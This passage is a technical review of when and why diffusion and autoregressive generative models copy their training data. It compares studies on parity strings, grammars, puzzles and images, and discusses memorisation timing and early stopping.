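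### When models copy parts more often than chance

Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues used such data in the experiment for which they devised λ, the estimated fraction of copied units. Their strings come from the Random Hierarchy Model, a set of rules that works like a simple grammar. It starts with one of six symbols and replaces it with one of the four pairs of symbols permitted for it, then replaces each new symbol in the same way. After four rounds, the string has 16 tokens. This takes 15 replacements, so there are 6 × 4¹⁵, or about 6.4 billion, valid strings.

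Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues made some strings more probable than others by giving the replacements unequal probabilities in one of the four rounds. In one version, the four options for each symbol had probabilities of 48%, 24%, 16% and 12%. The 20,000 training strings were all different, so repetition in the training set could not explain any preference for the more probable strings.

The convolutional diffusion models in this experiment replaced tokens with random symbols instead of adding Gaussian noise. They first learned the rules and produced new valid strings. Later, they began to copy half-strings too often while still combining them into new strings. λ rose above zero for half-strings before the researchers could detect any copies of whole strings, and it rose fastest for half-strings built with the most common replacements. Coverage cannot explain this, because λ already allows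 for the matches expected from fair sampling.

Copying was easier to see in wider networks. The widest, with 409 million parameters, was copying more than 95% of its strings after 4,000 passes through the data. A much narrower one had barely reached 10% after 100,000 passes, but it still copied half-strings more often than expected, so counting only whole copies would have greatly understated its copying.

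About when copying began, the models also started to use the most common replacements too often and rare ones too seldom, and the share of valid strings temporarily fell. This bias towards common replacements is separate from copying and does not by itself raise λ, which the researchers calculated separately for each replacement. The researchers suggest that the networks were storing training strings in capacity they had used for the rules, particularly the rarer ones. The fall in valid strings was smaller in larger networks, which fits this explanation but does not prove it.

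Similarly, whole strings made from common replacements tended to appear in the output earlier than those made from rare ones, except in the version with unequal probabilities in the first round, where the researchers found no such preference.

They found a similar sequence with 10,000 photographs from CelebA, a collection of celebrity portraits labelled with attributes such as "bald". The model's output shifted towards common attributes before it began copying portraits. It then copied portraits with common combinations of attributes earlier than others. This supports the findings about whole samples and overuse, but they did not calculate λ for parts of faces.

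Given these results, the absence of copied rows in the puzzles is not enough to show that DiT-S reused its training data benignly. The close match between its training and control rates for panels is better evidence, but it could still hide a small excess. Testing pairs of neighbouring panels from the same row would be more sensitive. Pairs are smaller than rows, but they have so many possible forms that chance matches would be much rarer than for single panels.

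### Which samples a model copies

*Local Coverage Governs Memorization in Diffusion Models* (Merger and Goldt, 2026) concludes that isolated samples are the most vulnerable to memorisation, which seems to contradict the finding that models copy common samples first. In that paper, "local coverage" means how densely the data fill the region around a point, not the share of valid units that occur in the training set.

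One theory treats a diffusion model as if it placed a small cloud of probability around each training sample. The model can generate samples between training samples where their clouds overlap, but an isolated cloud can only produce something close to its own training sample. The two cases can be distinguished by the expected number of training samples in a ball around a point. This is the probability that a true sample falls inside the ball, multiplied by the number of training samples. With 20,000 training samples and a probability of one in 100,000, the expected number is 0.2, so the ball is probably empty and the model has nothing to interpolate between. In very high dimensions, the theory predicts a sharp change from copying to generalisation when this number passes 1.

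Merger and Goldt tested the idea on subsets of CIFAR-10. They measured each training image's isolation by its average squared distance to its ten nearest neighbours. Copying increased gradually with isolation, with no sharp threshold. Cars and trucks, which vary more in pixel values, were copied more than aeroplanes and ships, many of which have similar blue backgrounds. As the training set grew, copying disappeared first in the dense regions.

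They identified copies with the ratio rule, which may exaggerate this pattern. The rule can miss an imperfect copy when other training images are close to the original, as they are in dense regions. Merger and Goldt checked that held-out images do not show the same trend, but held-out images are not imperfect copies, so the check does not rule out this bias. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also used the ratio rule in their CelebA experiment and still found that the model copied common portraits first.

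The two findings may be compatible because the studies measured different things. Merger and Goldt grouped the generated images by their nearest training image and asked how strongly that image dominated. Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues recorded when each training sample first appeared anywhere in the output, which also depends on how often the model generates anything like it. An isolated sample may strongly attract nearby points and still rarely appear, as López Amado and colleagues found with unusual images. The definitions of "common" also differ. A portrait can have ordinary attributes and still be far from every other portrait in pixel space. Recording both measures for the same model, using strings whose probabilities and distances are known exactly, would show how much of the disagreement remains.

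## Why autoregressive models repeat whole sequences

In an autoregressive model, each token depends on all the tokens before it. After enough tokens, only one training sample may still match, and the model may then reproduce the rest of that sample. Training can make this repetition more likely, because the model is always given the correct earlier tokens and may learn to predict the later ones without learning how the whole sequence fits together. A diffusion model that relies on nearby values can instead copy from different training samples in different parts of its output.

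### Prefixes with only one continuation

A prefix is the run of tokens at the start of a sequence. As shown earlier, a perfectly fitted model gives each possible next token a probability equal to its frequency after that prefix in the training set. Long prefixes seldom repeat (*Efficient Training of Language Models with Compact and Consistent Next Token Distributions*, 2024). If a prefix occurs in only one training sample, only one token ever follows it, so the model gives that token a probability of 100%. Adding the token makes a longer prefix that also occurs only in that sample, so the model continues in the same way to the end of the sample.

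Wang, Finn and Liu's parity strings with six-bit groups show how early a prefix can identify a single training string. The first five bits of each group are free, and the rule determines the sixth. The first 12 bits contain 10 free bits, which gives 1,024 valid prefixes, each shared by about four of the 4,096 training strings. After 15 bits there are 8,192 valid prefixes, and most training strings have a prefix that no other training string shares.

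| Bits so far | Valid prefixes | Training strings per valid prefix | Training strings with a unique prefix | Lowest possible training loss on the next bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 32 | 128 | 0% | 0.69 |
| 10 | 512 | 8 | under 0.1% | 0.62 |
| 12 | 1,024 | 4 | 2% | 0.54 |
| 15 | 8,192 | 0.5 | 61% | 0.15 |
| 18 | 32,768 | 0.125 | 88% | 0.04 |

These illustrative figures assume random training strings and a model that fits every frequency exactly. A model that had learned only the rule would have a loss of log 2, or 0.69, on every free bit.

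Wang, Finn and Liu measured the loss of a trained GPT at each position. Learning the rule affected the loss on the last bit of each group, which is the only bit the rule determines. When the model began to copy, its loss on training strings diverged from its loss on new valid strings at every position from about the 11th onwards.

At that point, about eight training strings still share each prefix. But eight random bits split evenly between −1 and +1 only 27% of the time, so a model can already lower its training loss by memorising which value is more common after each prefix. This would explain why the losses separate before most prefixes are unique. If so, the separation should begin at about bit 15 for a training set eight times as large. Wang, Finn and Liu also trained GPTs on 32,768 strings, so this prediction would be easy to check.

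They hypothesise that repeated prefixes also explain why their GPT started copying more abruptly than their diffusion model. On every pass through the data, the GPT receives the same 147,456 combinations of prefix and next bit. The diffusion model receives each string with fresh noise, which may make the strings harder to memorise.

### Copying after a partial match

Studies of language models support the idea that a longer prefix makes copying more likely. *Is Memorization Context-Sensitive?* (2026) gave three models the first 32, 64 or 128 tokens of a passage. Longer prefixes made the memorised continuation more probable and reduced the effect of putting other text before the prefix.

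However, a model may not need the whole prefix. *Understanding Memorisation in LLMs* (2024) tested how well models recalled tokens in 1,024-token strings when given only the last few tokens before each one. Pretrained models usually did well. Models without pretraining did much worse with a shortened prefix, in most cases hardly better than random guessing.

Partial matches could explain some of the copying in the puzzle study. A first panel with three objects has so many possible forms that it will rarely occur twice in 140,000 training puzzles. After a panel that occurs only once, a model that exactly matched the training frequencies could only continue with the rest of that puzzle. But nearly three-quarters of the rows GPT2-M copied were in puzzles that were new as a whole. It may have copied a first row and then diverged from the training puzzle, or it may have started copying a row after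 generating a new one. In the second case, the full prefix did not occur in the training set, so the model must have used only part of it. Counting copied rows by their position in the puzzle would help to distinguish these cases.

### Learning without a plan

In *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024), Bachmann and Nagarajan distinguish between how a model predicts tokens during training and during generation. During training, the model predicts each token from the true earlier tokens, a method known as teacher forcing. During generation, it uses the tokens it has already produced.

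*Roll the dice & look before you leap* (Nagarajan, Wu et al., 2025) argues that teacher forcing can lead to excessive memorisation. Its simplest example is sibling discovery. A hidden graph connects each of m parents to n children, and each training sample lists two children followed by the parent they share. The model has to generate new triplets of this kind.

The easiest way to generate a triplet of two children and their parent is to choose the parent first, pick two of its children, and write the parent last. The choice of parent acts as a plan for the whole triplet. A model that works this way only needs to store m·n facts about which children belong to which parent.

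With teacher forcing, the model already has both children in its input when it predicts the parent, so it can look up the parent they share. Nagarajan and colleagues argue that it learns this shortcut early, and that training then does little to teach it to choose the parent in advance. It must instead learn directly which children can follow which others. With m parents and n children per parent, this takes about m·n² facts, because each parent has about n² ordered pairs of children.

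The default version has 5 parents with 500 children each. A model with a plan has to learn 2,500 facts, and one without a plan has to learn about 1.25 million. In the largest model's training set of 50,000 triplets, each child appears about 40 times, which is plenty for learning its parent. But each first child appears with only about 20 of the 500 possible second children. A model that learns only these pairs will mostly repeat its training data, whereas a perfect model would produce a training triplet only about 4% of the time.

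This argument is not a proof, because the model has to learn each child's parent to use the shortcut, and a network could in principle reuse that knowledge to choose the second child. Experiments are needed to show whether real networks do this.

### Testing the argument

Nagarajan and colleagues used four tasks.

| Task | Valid output | What counts as a copy |
|---|---|---|
| Sibling discovery | Two children followed by their shared parent | A training triplet |
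| Triangle discovery | Three connected points in a hidden graph | A training triangle, in any order |
| Circle construction | A shuffled list of links that form a closed loop | The same shuffling pattern as in a training list, even with different points |
| Line construction | A shuffled list of links that form a line | The same shuffling pattern as in a training list, even with different points |

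The discovery tasks require a model to remember a particular graph, while the construction tasks only require it to follow a rule.

Their main measure, "algorithmic creativity", is the number of distinct outputs that are both valid and new, divided by the total number of outputs. Suppose 100 outputs include 30 invalid ones, 40 copies and 30 that are valid and new. If those 30 contain only 20 different results, the score is 20%. A low score can come from errors, copying or repetition. Copying was the main cause in almost all of their settings.

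The first experiment compared two ways of training Gemma, a pretrained language model with 2 billion parameters. One version was trained only to predict the next token. The other was also trained on a multi-token objective, which replaces the earlier tokens with dummy tokens, so the model has to predict the whole sequence without seeing any of it. The multi-token version scored nearly five times as high on the discovery tasks and copied less. Both versions generated their output one token at a time, so the difference must come from training.

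The researchers also compared a GPT-2 model with 86 million parameters and a masked diffusion model with 90 million. These models are much closer in size than DiT-S and GPT2-M in the puzzle study. The diffusion model scored higher on all four tasks, by up to a factor of five. Models with about 400 million parameters showed a similar pattern.

The diffusion model also copied less than GPT-2 on the discovery tasks, but slightly more on the construction tasks. It still scored higher on the construction tasks, so it must have produced fewer invalid or repeated outputs. Diffusion can therefore produce more new, valid samples even when it doesn't copy less.

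The advantage also depended on the data format. In triangle discovery, the diffusion model did much better than GPT-2 when each triangle was a list of three links, but all the small models did equally badly when it was a list of three points. Nagarajan and colleagues also expect the gap between the training methods to shrink with enough data, since even a model without a plan can learn the pairs if its training data includes most of them.

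The researchers tested whether multi-token training reduces copying simply by leaving the model less capacity to memorise. They placed a seed, a string of random letters, before each training example. When they gave the multi-token model a seed from training, it reproduced the matching example perfectly, which showed that it had memorised the training set. With new seeds, it copied much less and did not usually repeat training examples.

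The results with seeds also show a limit of the prefix argument. When each training example follows a seed of ten random letters, its prefix is unique from the start. A new seed creates a prefix that never occurred in training, so the training frequencies do not determine what should follow. The next-token models still copied heavily after new seeds, so copying does not require an exact match with a training prefix.

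The shortcut argument cannot explain all copying by autoregressive models either. In the parity strings, every free bit is random and independent of the others, so there is no plan for the model to miss. The GPT of Wang, Finn and Liu still copied training strings after long enough training. The puzzles could involve both mechanisms, because the rule that links the three rows may act as a plan. Wang and colleagues did not test whether a different training objective would reduce the copying.

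### Errors that build up during generation

Autoregressive models may have another weakness, separate from copying. Wang and colleagues were surprised that GPT-2 could complete puzzles well but often failed to generate consistent ones from scratch. Citing Yann LeCun, they suggest that errors may compound. If every token has a small chance of being wrong, the chance that a whole sequence is right falls exponentially with its length. An autoregressive model also cannot go back to correct a mistake, while the kind of diffusion model they used can change any part of a puzzle until the last step.

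A constant rate of small errors does not explain both of GPT2-M's scores, so the model probably also chooses the wrong rule in many cases. If each of a puzzle's 81 positions had an independent 1.3% chance of an error that broke the rule, about 35% of puzzles would be consistent, close to GPT2-M's score of 34.6%. But at that error rate, the model would correctly complete a missing panel, which has nine positions, 89% of the time, and its actual score was 62.4%.

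The results can also be explained without assuming that early errors make later ones more likely. GPT2-M's score lies within the 24% to 39% range calculated earlier, which assumed that errors in different rows are independent.

GPT-2 generated fewer consistent puzzles as its training set grew. Compounding errors alone do not easily explain this either, because more data should make the model's next-token predictions more accurate.

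Wang and colleagues did not test the compounding-error hypothesis, but they suggested trying beam search, which keeps several partial sequences and favours those with the highest overall probability. However, if a model has memorised training puzzles, those puzzles may be among its most probable sequences, so beam search could improve consistency by increasing copying. A fair test would therefore measure consistency among new puzzles only.

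Copying also raises the count of exact matches, while compounding errors lower it. A row has 27 positions, so if each had a 1.3% chance of error, about 30% of copied rows would contain at least one mistake, and an exact-match count would classify them as new.

The evidence for the shortcut argument is stronger because Nagarajan and colleagues changed how they trained Gemma but not how it generated samples. Compounding errors are also less likely to matter in sibling discovery, where each sample lists only three items.

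### Token order

A model that fits the training data perfectly reproduces the empirical distribution whatever the token order, but the order does affect how soon prefixes become unique. If the parity strings listed all their free bits first, 61% of training strings would have a unique prefix after 13 bits instead of 15.

It can also affect what a model learns before the model reaches a perfect fit. In sibling discovery, if the parent comes first, the model doesn't need to plan ahead, because it can choose a parent and then pick its children. As the shortcut argument predicts, putting the parent first improved the score of next-token training, but the score remained far below that of multi-token training on the original order. Multi-token training with the parent first scored highest.

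The shortcut therefore explains only part of the copying. Even when the parent comes first, each first child appears with only about 20 second children in the training data, so a model that fits these frequencies exactly will still copy training sequences.

Reordering does not help with the other three tasks, because no point or link in a triangle, circle or line has a special role. A fixed order that helps with one dataset may therefore not help with another. A later section covers training on random orders instead.

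### Temperature and generation steps

Temperature can strongly affect copying when a model has only partly memorised a sample. After 15 bits of a parity string with groups of six, 17 free bits remain. Suppose that at a temperature of 1, a model gives each memorised free bit a probability of 90% and each bit that the rule determines a probability of 99%.

| Temperature | Probability of each memorised free bit | Chance of copying all 17 | Chance that all six rule-determined bits in a string are right |
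|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 98.8% | 81% | 99.9% |
| 1 | 90% | 17% | 94% |
| 2 | 75% | 0.8% | 56% |

In this invented example, halving the temperature makes copying almost five times as likely. Doubling it nearly eliminates copying but makes the model break the rule in almost half of its strings. A lower copying rate at a high temperature is therefore weak evidence of better generalisation. The puzzle and parity studies avoided this distortion by sampling at a temperature of 1.

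Nagarajan and colleagues also used greedy sampling, which produces the same output every time without a seed. With different seeds, it produced varied and often new output. But for GPT-2 on sibling discovery, seeds raised the score by increasing variety and did little to reduce copying.

Both GPT-2 and the diffusion model sampled only from the 50 most probable tokens at each step, which may also have affected the comparison between them. In sibling discovery, 500 children can validly follow the first one. If a model gives the highest probabilities to the pairs it has memorised, this limit will remove many new pairs and raise the copying rate.

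The number of generation steps also affects how often masked diffusion models copy training samples. Luo and colleagues prove that, for a fixed order of filling in the tokens, using smaller steps cannot reduce the probability of reproducing a training sample, assuming that seeing more of the correct tokens never makes the rest harder to recover. In the earlier example with the strings AAA, ABB and BAB, filling in the letters one by one always produced a copy, while filling in two at once did so only half of the time. Autoregressive models generate one token at a time, which is the smallest possible step. Two models with identical predictions can therefore copy at different rates if one fills in several tokens per step.

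## When copying begins during training

Both kinds of model can produce new samples that obey the rule, and both can copy, so a copying rate depends partly on how long training lasted. Wang, Finn and Liu tested their parity models throughout training to find when each model learned the rule and when it began to copy. With 4,096 training strings, their autoregressive model began to copy after about 420 passes over the data, and a diffusion model of the same depth and width began after about 29,000.

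### Following a training run

To follow a run, a researcher saves versions of the model (checkpoints) at intervals, generates samples from each, and records the memorisation rate and the share of rule-valid samples. Wang, Finn and Liu also measured the model's loss on the training strings, on valid strings outside the training set, and on random strings that need not obey the rule.

The ideal values of these losses at each stage are easy to calculate for an autoregressive model. The table gives the average per bit for 4,096 training strings with groups of six bits.

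| What the model has learned | Training strings | Held-out valid strings | Random strings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only that each bit is −1 or +1 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 |
| The rule | 0.58 | 0.58 | above 0.69 |
| The training set | 0.23 | above 0.58 | above 0.69 |

A model that has learned the rule can predict the last bit of every group, which removes a sixth of the loss on valid strings. On random strings, half of these confident predictions are wrong, so the loss rises. The curve for random strings therefore separates from the training and held-out curves when the model learns the rule. A model that has memorised the training set gives each training string a probability of 1/4,096, so its loss per bit is log(4,096)/36, or 0.23. Its loss on held-out strings rises, so a gap between the training and held-out curves is a sign of memorisation.

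The diffusion model's denoising losses separated in the same order, and both gaps opened before the corresponding change appeared in the generated strings.

Every copy is valid, so copying can raise the share of valid samples even when a model hasn't learned the rule. It therefore helps to check the new samples separately. If v is the share of all samples that are valid and m is the memorisation rate, the share of new samples that are valid is (v − m)/(1 − m). Suppose a model trained on groups of 12 bits copies 40% of its strings and chooses every bit of the others at random. One in eight random strings is valid, so only 12.5% of its new strings are valid, but the copies raise v to 47.5%.

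Wang, Finn and Liu define the rule-learning time as the first step at which the share of valid strings reliably exceeds 90%, and the memorisation time as the first step at which the memorisation rate reliably exceeds 10%. For their fits, they raise the memorisation threshold by the rate expected from a perfect model, which matters when a rule allows few strings. With groups of two bits, there are only 262,144 valid strings, so a perfect model trained on 32,768 of them would reproduce a training string 12.5% of the time.

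A model is already copying about one string in ten by its memorisation time, so the first copies appear before then. New strings start drifting towards the training set even before the first copies appear.

### What changes the two times

The main diffusion model, DiT-mini, has six layers and about 16.5 million parameters. It learned the rule after about 1,000 steps for groups of two bits, 10,000 for groups of three and 100,000 for groups of four. Only some runs learned the rule with groups of six, and none did with larger groups.

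The memorisation time hardly depended on the rule. It depended on the number of training strings, N, approximately as

memorisation time ≈ 35 · N^1.14 steps

For N = 4,096, this gives about 460,000 steps, or about 29,000 passes over the data at 256 strings per step. Separate fits for each group size give between 365,000 and 620,000 steps, and the number does not increase steadily for harder rules.

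The formula is less certain for large datasets. It predicts that a DiT-mini trained on more than about 8,100 strings would not reach its memorisation time within the million-step runs, so larger datasets can have contributed little to the fit.

Adding data had much less effect on the rule-learning time. Between 1,024 and 65,536 training strings, the learning curves for groups of two and three bits were indistinguishable, and learning was only slightly slower for groups of four and six bits. More data therefore lengthens the period in which a model produces valid strings without copying, which Wang, Finn and Liu call the innovation window.

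Larger models learned the rule sooner but also began copying sooner, so the window between the two was not necessarily longer. The smallest diffusion model, with 2.2 million parameters, hardly copied within a million steps.

### The autoregressive model copies much sooner

GPT-mini, which has the same depth and width as DiT-mini, also learned the rule before it began copying, at least for groups of up to six bits. Its memorisation time was again nearly proportional to dataset size and changed little with the rule, but was far shorter than DiT-mini's.

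| Model | Fitted memorisation time in steps | Steps for N = 4,096 | Passes over the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| DiT-mini | 35 · N^1.14 | 460,000 | 29,000 |
| GPT-mini | 2.1 · N^0.97 | 6,700 | 420 |
| GPT-B (12 layers, twice as wide) | 0.5 · N^1.06 | 3,400 | 210 |

DiT-mini took nearly 70 times as many steps as GPT-mini. The ratio of computing times was similar because each step took about as long in both models. A million DiT-mini steps took about eight hours, and 100,000 GPT-mini steps took about 50 minutes.

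Copying also rose abruptly in GPT-mini but gradually in DiT-mini. When DiT-mini generated strings from the same set of starting noises throughout training, nearly all the strings became valid at about the same time but became copies one by one. Many switched back and forth between a copy and a new string from one checkpoint to the next, and the copying rate rose because slightly more switched to copies than switched back.

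A diffusion model therefore gives a researcher more time to notice copying and stop training. For GPT-mini, the window between learning the rule and memorising can be very short when the rule is hard. With groups of six bits, repeated runs took about 2,000 to 20,000 steps to learn the rule. The fitted memorisation time for that group size is about 9,300 steps, so a slow run may have little or no window.

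Raising the weight decay, a penalty on large weights, delayed copying in GPT-mini more than it delayed rule learning. The usual setting is 0.01, and the gap between rule learning and copying was widest at 0.3. In DiT-mini, weight decay had little effect on the memorisation time, and the highest settings interfered with rule learning.

### Counting rules, Latin squares and Sudoku

Wang, Finn and Liu repeated the diffusion experiment with other rules. One rule required each 36-bit string to contain exactly K values of +1. For every K they tried, DiT-mini learned this rule about as quickly as parity in groups of two, although the rule involves all 36 bits.

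The number of bits involved is therefore only part of what makes parity hard. To satisfy a counting rule, a model only needs to determine whether the total is too high or too low, and each bit contributes to that total separately. In parity, the correct value of a bit is the product of all the others in its group, so changing any one of them reverses the answer.

The memorisation time was again similar for the different rules, but the share of samples expected to match training strings by chance varies greatly between them. For example, only 7,140 strings contain exactly three values of +1, so a perfect model trained on 4,096 of them would produce a training string 57% of the time.

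In a six-by-six Latin square, each of six symbols appears once in every row and column. The Sudoku version also requires each symbol to appear once in every two-by-three block. DiT-mini learned a rule about rows alone within about 1,000 steps, but when the rule also covered columns, it learned to satisfy the column requirement much later. It eventually produced many new, valid Latin squares and Sudoku grids, though less accurately than on the easier binary rules. Here too, copying began well after rule learning.

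The encoding of the symbols strongly affected how much the model copied. When each symbol was a single number between −1 and 1, the model eventually copied. When each symbol was a list of one 1 and five 0s, it copied much less, and for most tasks it did not reach the memorisation threshold during training. Wang, Finn and Liu suggest that the second encoding puts valid grids farther apart, so a training grid's basin of attraction has to grow more before it includes neighbouring grids. Adjacent symbols are 0.4 apart in the first encoding, whereas any two different symbols are about 1.4 apart in the second.

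### Why more data delays copying

Image models show nearly the same relationship between dataset size and memorisation time. In *Why Diffusion Models Don't Memorize*, Bonnaire, Urfin and colleagues (2025) trained diffusion models on 128 to 32,768 small greyscale portraits from CelebA. Image quality levelled off after about 100,000 steps, whatever the size of the dataset. Copying, measured with the ratio rule, began after about 300 steps per training image, or about 307,000 steps for 1,024 images. At this rate, a model trained on fewer than about 330 images would start copying before its image quality levelled off.

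*Bigger Isn't Always Memorizing* (Favero, Sclocchi and Wyart, 2025) found that memorisation time was also roughly proportional to dataset size for much larger image models of about 500 million parameters and for a masked diffusion model trained on text.

Bonnaire and colleagues found that copying began later in proportion to the number of training images, even when models used the whole dataset at every step. With a fixed number of samples per step, a model trains on each image less often when the dataset is larger, which could explain the delay. When every step uses the whole dataset, the number of repetitions after a given number of steps does not depend on the dataset's size, so repetition cannot explain the delay there.

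They attribute the delay before copying to the shape of the function that the network has to learn. At low noise, the optimal denoiser for a finite dataset changes abruptly between one training sample and the next, while the denoiser for the true distribution is much smoother. Neural networks tend to learn smooth functions first, so the network can come close to the smoother denoiser long before it reproduces the abrupt changes that lead to copying.

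Bonnaire and colleagues analyse this in a simplified two-layer network in which only the second layer is trained. Training proceeds independently along different directions, each at its own speed. When the dataset is large and the network is much larger still, these speeds fall into two groups. The fast directions depend on the overall statistics of the data and produce generalisation. The slow ones depend on the particular training samples, and the time needed to learn them grows in proportion to the number of samples. The calculation treats one noise level at a time, so it explains the pattern but does not predict the number of training steps for a real model.

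### The puzzle study reconsidered

Given these results, the diffusion model in the puzzle study may have copied no rows because its training ended too soon. Wang and colleagues state that DiT-S and GPT2-S trained for the same number of steps, which implies a million for DiT-S. They don't report its batch size. If it was 64, as for GPT-2, DiT-S made about 460 passes over its 140,000 training puzzles. If it was 256, as in the parity study, it made about 1,800.

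The table compares the puzzle models with forecasts from the parity study. It gives the forecasts in both steps and passes because the two studies may have used different batch sizes, and because the experiments in which each step used the whole dataset show that passes alone do not determine when copying begins.

| | GPT2-M | DiT-S |
|---|---|---|
| Length of training | 1 million steps, 460 passes | 1 million steps, 460 passes if the batch size was 64 |
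| Parity forecast in steps, for N = 140,000 | 210,000 | 26 million |
| Parity forecast in passes, from N = 4,096 | 420 | 29,000 |
| Start of excess copying | about 250,000 steps, 114 passes | not seen |

By either forecast, training of DiT-S stopped long before its memorisation time. Reaching 29,000 passes in a million steps would have taken a batch size of about 4,000. DiT-S has twice as many layers as DiT-mini, so it might copy sooner, but probably not 26 times sooner. In the parity study, GPT-B had twice the layers and width of GPT-mini, and its memorisation time was about half as long.

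The forecast in steps is fairly close for GPT2-M, but partly by luck. The forecast is for when 10% of whole samples are copies, while excess copying began when the training and control curves separated. GPT2-M never reached 10%, as only 4.1% of its puzzles were copies at the end of training. The parity model was copying everything soon after its memorisation time. This difference may be because the puzzle study gradually lowered the learning rate for GPT-2, which makes later steps smaller. The puzzles may also be harder to memorise, in which case DiT-S would have needed even longer.

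If diffusion models memorise puzzles on a timetable similar to the one for parity strings, DiT-S was still within its innovation window when it produced no copied rows, and it might begin copying after much longer training. The two families would then differ mainly in how quickly they memorise. The practical difference would still be large, since GPT2-M was already copying 14.9% of its rows after the same number of steps.

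The smallest puzzle datasets offer indirect evidence. The diffusion models trained on 400 puzzles per rule (14,000 in total) rarely generated consistent puzzles, so they cannot have been reproducing many whole training puzzles accurately. The parity formula gives a memorisation time of about 1.9 million steps for 14,000 samples, so it would predict no copying if these models trained for a million steps like the others.

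A more direct test would be to train DiT-S on only 1,000 puzzles. The parity formula predicts that copying would begin after about 92,000 steps. If no copies appeared after several million steps, autoregressive and diffusion models would differ in more than how soon they begin copying, at least for puzzles.

### Stopping in time

The simplest way to use these findings is to stop training when the training and held-out losses begin to separate. Waiting for exact copies is riskier, since the model's behaviour changes before they become common. In the experiments of Bonnaire and colleagues, the gap between the losses also consistently opened before copying began. For a diffusion model, the losses should be measured at intermediate noise levels, because an average over all levels can hide a small gap.

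Stopping training early need not reduce image quality. Favero and colleagues trained an image model on 16,384 CIFAR-10 photographs and stopped when the losses separated. None of the model's generated images were copies, and its Fréchet Inception Distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real images, was 5.4 (lower is better). Stopping early prevented little copying in this case, because only about 1% of the images would have been copies even at the end of the full run. Early stopping mattered more for the smaller datasets, where copying reached 100%.

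A held-out set leaves less data for training, which is a problem when there are only a few thousand samples. An alternative is to train two models on separate halves of the data and generate samples from the same starting noise. Favero and colleagues did this with two sets of 2,048 portraits. The two models produced nearly identical images until copying began, after which each model's images became more similar to its own training set. But this method also leaves each model with only half of the data.

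Short trial runs can help plan a longer one. If copying begins after 50,000 steps with 500 samples, it should begin after roughly 200,000 steps with 2,000 samples, or somewhat later if the exponent is slightly above 1. The model, batch size, learning rate and encoding must stay the same, because changing any of them may change the number of steps per sample. The image models of Bonnaire and colleagues began copying after about 300 steps per sample, compared with about 110 for DiT-mini and 1.6 for GPT-mini.

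Collecting more data is the most reliable way to lengthen the window, because it delays copying without greatly delaying generalisation. Using a smaller model is less reliable. Bonnaire and colleagues found that doubling the width of their networks halved both the time to good image quality and the memorisation time. A narrower model therefore takes longer to start copying, but it also takes proportionally longer to produce good images. Only a model too small to represent the training set avoids copying however long it trains.

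### When copying comes before the rule

Early stopping works only if the model learns the rule before it starts copying. With groups of six bits, DiT-mini failed to learn the rule from 1,024 or 2,048 strings because copying came first. The output of such a run goes from new strings that break the rule to valid copies of training strings, and no checkpoint in between gives mostly new, valid strings.

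More data can solve this problem by delaying copying. Wang, Finn and Liu obtained successful runs for groups of six with 4,096, 8,192 and 16,384 strings. However, only two of three runs learned the rule with 4,096 strings, and only one of three did so within a million steps with 65,536. Copying should have been far off in the runs with 65,536 strings, so their failures suggest that the rule itself was hard to find. Repeating a run with a different random seed may therefore help.

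A model can also learn part of a rule before it starts copying. Favero and colleagues trained diffusion models on strings from the Random Hierarchy Model, the grammar that Aparicio Rodriguez and colleagues also used. With moderate amounts of data, the models learned only the lowest levels of the grammar before copying began. If training stops at that point, the models generate strings whose small pieces are correct but do not fit together. With larger datasets, the models learned the whole grammar first.

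When no exact rule is available, the same failure is harder to notice. In *Probing Cosmology with Diffusion Models*, Pan and Kern (2026) trained models on simulated maps of hydrogen in the universe. With 64 training maps, the output nearly reproduced them. With 1,024, it no longer did, but it lacked about a third of the large-scale variation found in real simulations. The estimated range for the density of matter should have contained the true value about 68% of the time, but did so in only 15 of 32 test cases, compared with 27 for real simulations. Results improved with 4,096 maps or more. Every model was trained for 200,000 steps, so each map was repeated more often in the smaller datasets, and the experiment does not separate the effect of dataset size from that of repetition.

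## Whether the contrast holds for text and images

On parity strings, an autoregressive model began copying about 70 times sooner than a diffusion model of the same depth and width. Studies of text and images also tend to find that autoregressive models memorise sooner, but many of them measure overfitting (a rise in held-out loss as training continues) or the diversity of generated samples instead of copying.

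These measures can give different results for the same model. A model that produced each of its 4,096 training strings equally often would have diverse output even though it copied every string. If a model began every story with "Once upon a time", its output would be repetitive, but the phrase would match a control set about as often as the training set, so it would not be evidence of copying. Overfitting is more closely related to copying, but a model can overfit and still generate new samples.

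To attribute a difference to the type of model, an experiment also has to match the training data, model size, number of passes over the data and decoding (the procedure that turns predictions into samples).

### Repeating a small text collection

Prabhudesai, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion Beats Autoregressive in Data-Constrained Settings*, trained 100 autoregressive models and 100 masked diffusion models on English web text. The models had between 7 million and 2.5 billion parameters, and each trained on 25, 50 or 100 million unique tokens for up to 800 passes. Both families used the same transformer design and training settings, and differed only in which tokens they could see and which they predicted.

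With 100 million tokens, the best autoregressive model reached a held-out loss of 3.71 after 50 passes, and longer training increased the loss. The best diffusion model reached 3.55 after 500 passes. No diffusion model overfitted within the computing budget, so the point at which they stop improving is unknown.

The diffusion models needed this extra training. After a single pass, with the model size earlier research recommends for one pass, their loss was 10.65, compared with 7.07 for the autoregressive models.

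An autoregressive model's loss is exact, but a masked diffusion model's loss is an upper bound on its true value, so the diffusion model's real advantage could be larger than 0.16. The experiment compares only losses, so it shows that autoregressive models overfit sooner but doesn't measure how often either kind of model copies its training data.

### Training on several token orders

One explanation for the difference is that masked diffusion models train on more varied prediction tasks. For a 36-bit string, an autoregressive model learns the same 36 predictions on every pass, while a masked diffusion model can train on any of about 69 billion maskings of the string.

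Prabhudesai and colleagues tested this explanation by training autoregressive models on reordered text. The models had 278 million parameters and trained for 100 passes over the data, either on text in its normal order only or with up to 15 random reorderings as well. Each additional set of orders lowered the held-out loss and delayed overfitting. With 16 orders in total, the loss came close to that of the diffusion models.

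This is good evidence for the explanation because the models still predicted one token at a time. If training uses the 16 orders equally, each text appears in any one order only about six times in 100 passes. This makes memorising which token follows a particular prefix less useful, because the same token has a different prefix in another order, but learning which words tend to occur together helps in every order.

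Variety can delay memorisation but does not remove the incentive for it, because a perfect fit means copying in any token order.

In *Demystifying Training-Time Augmentation for Data-Constrained Language Model Pretraining*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared other ways of varying the task. They trained a 150-million-parameter autoregressive model on 75 million tokens of web text.

| Change during training | Lowest held-out loss | Passes needed to reach it |
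|---|---|---|
| None | 4.015 | 16 |
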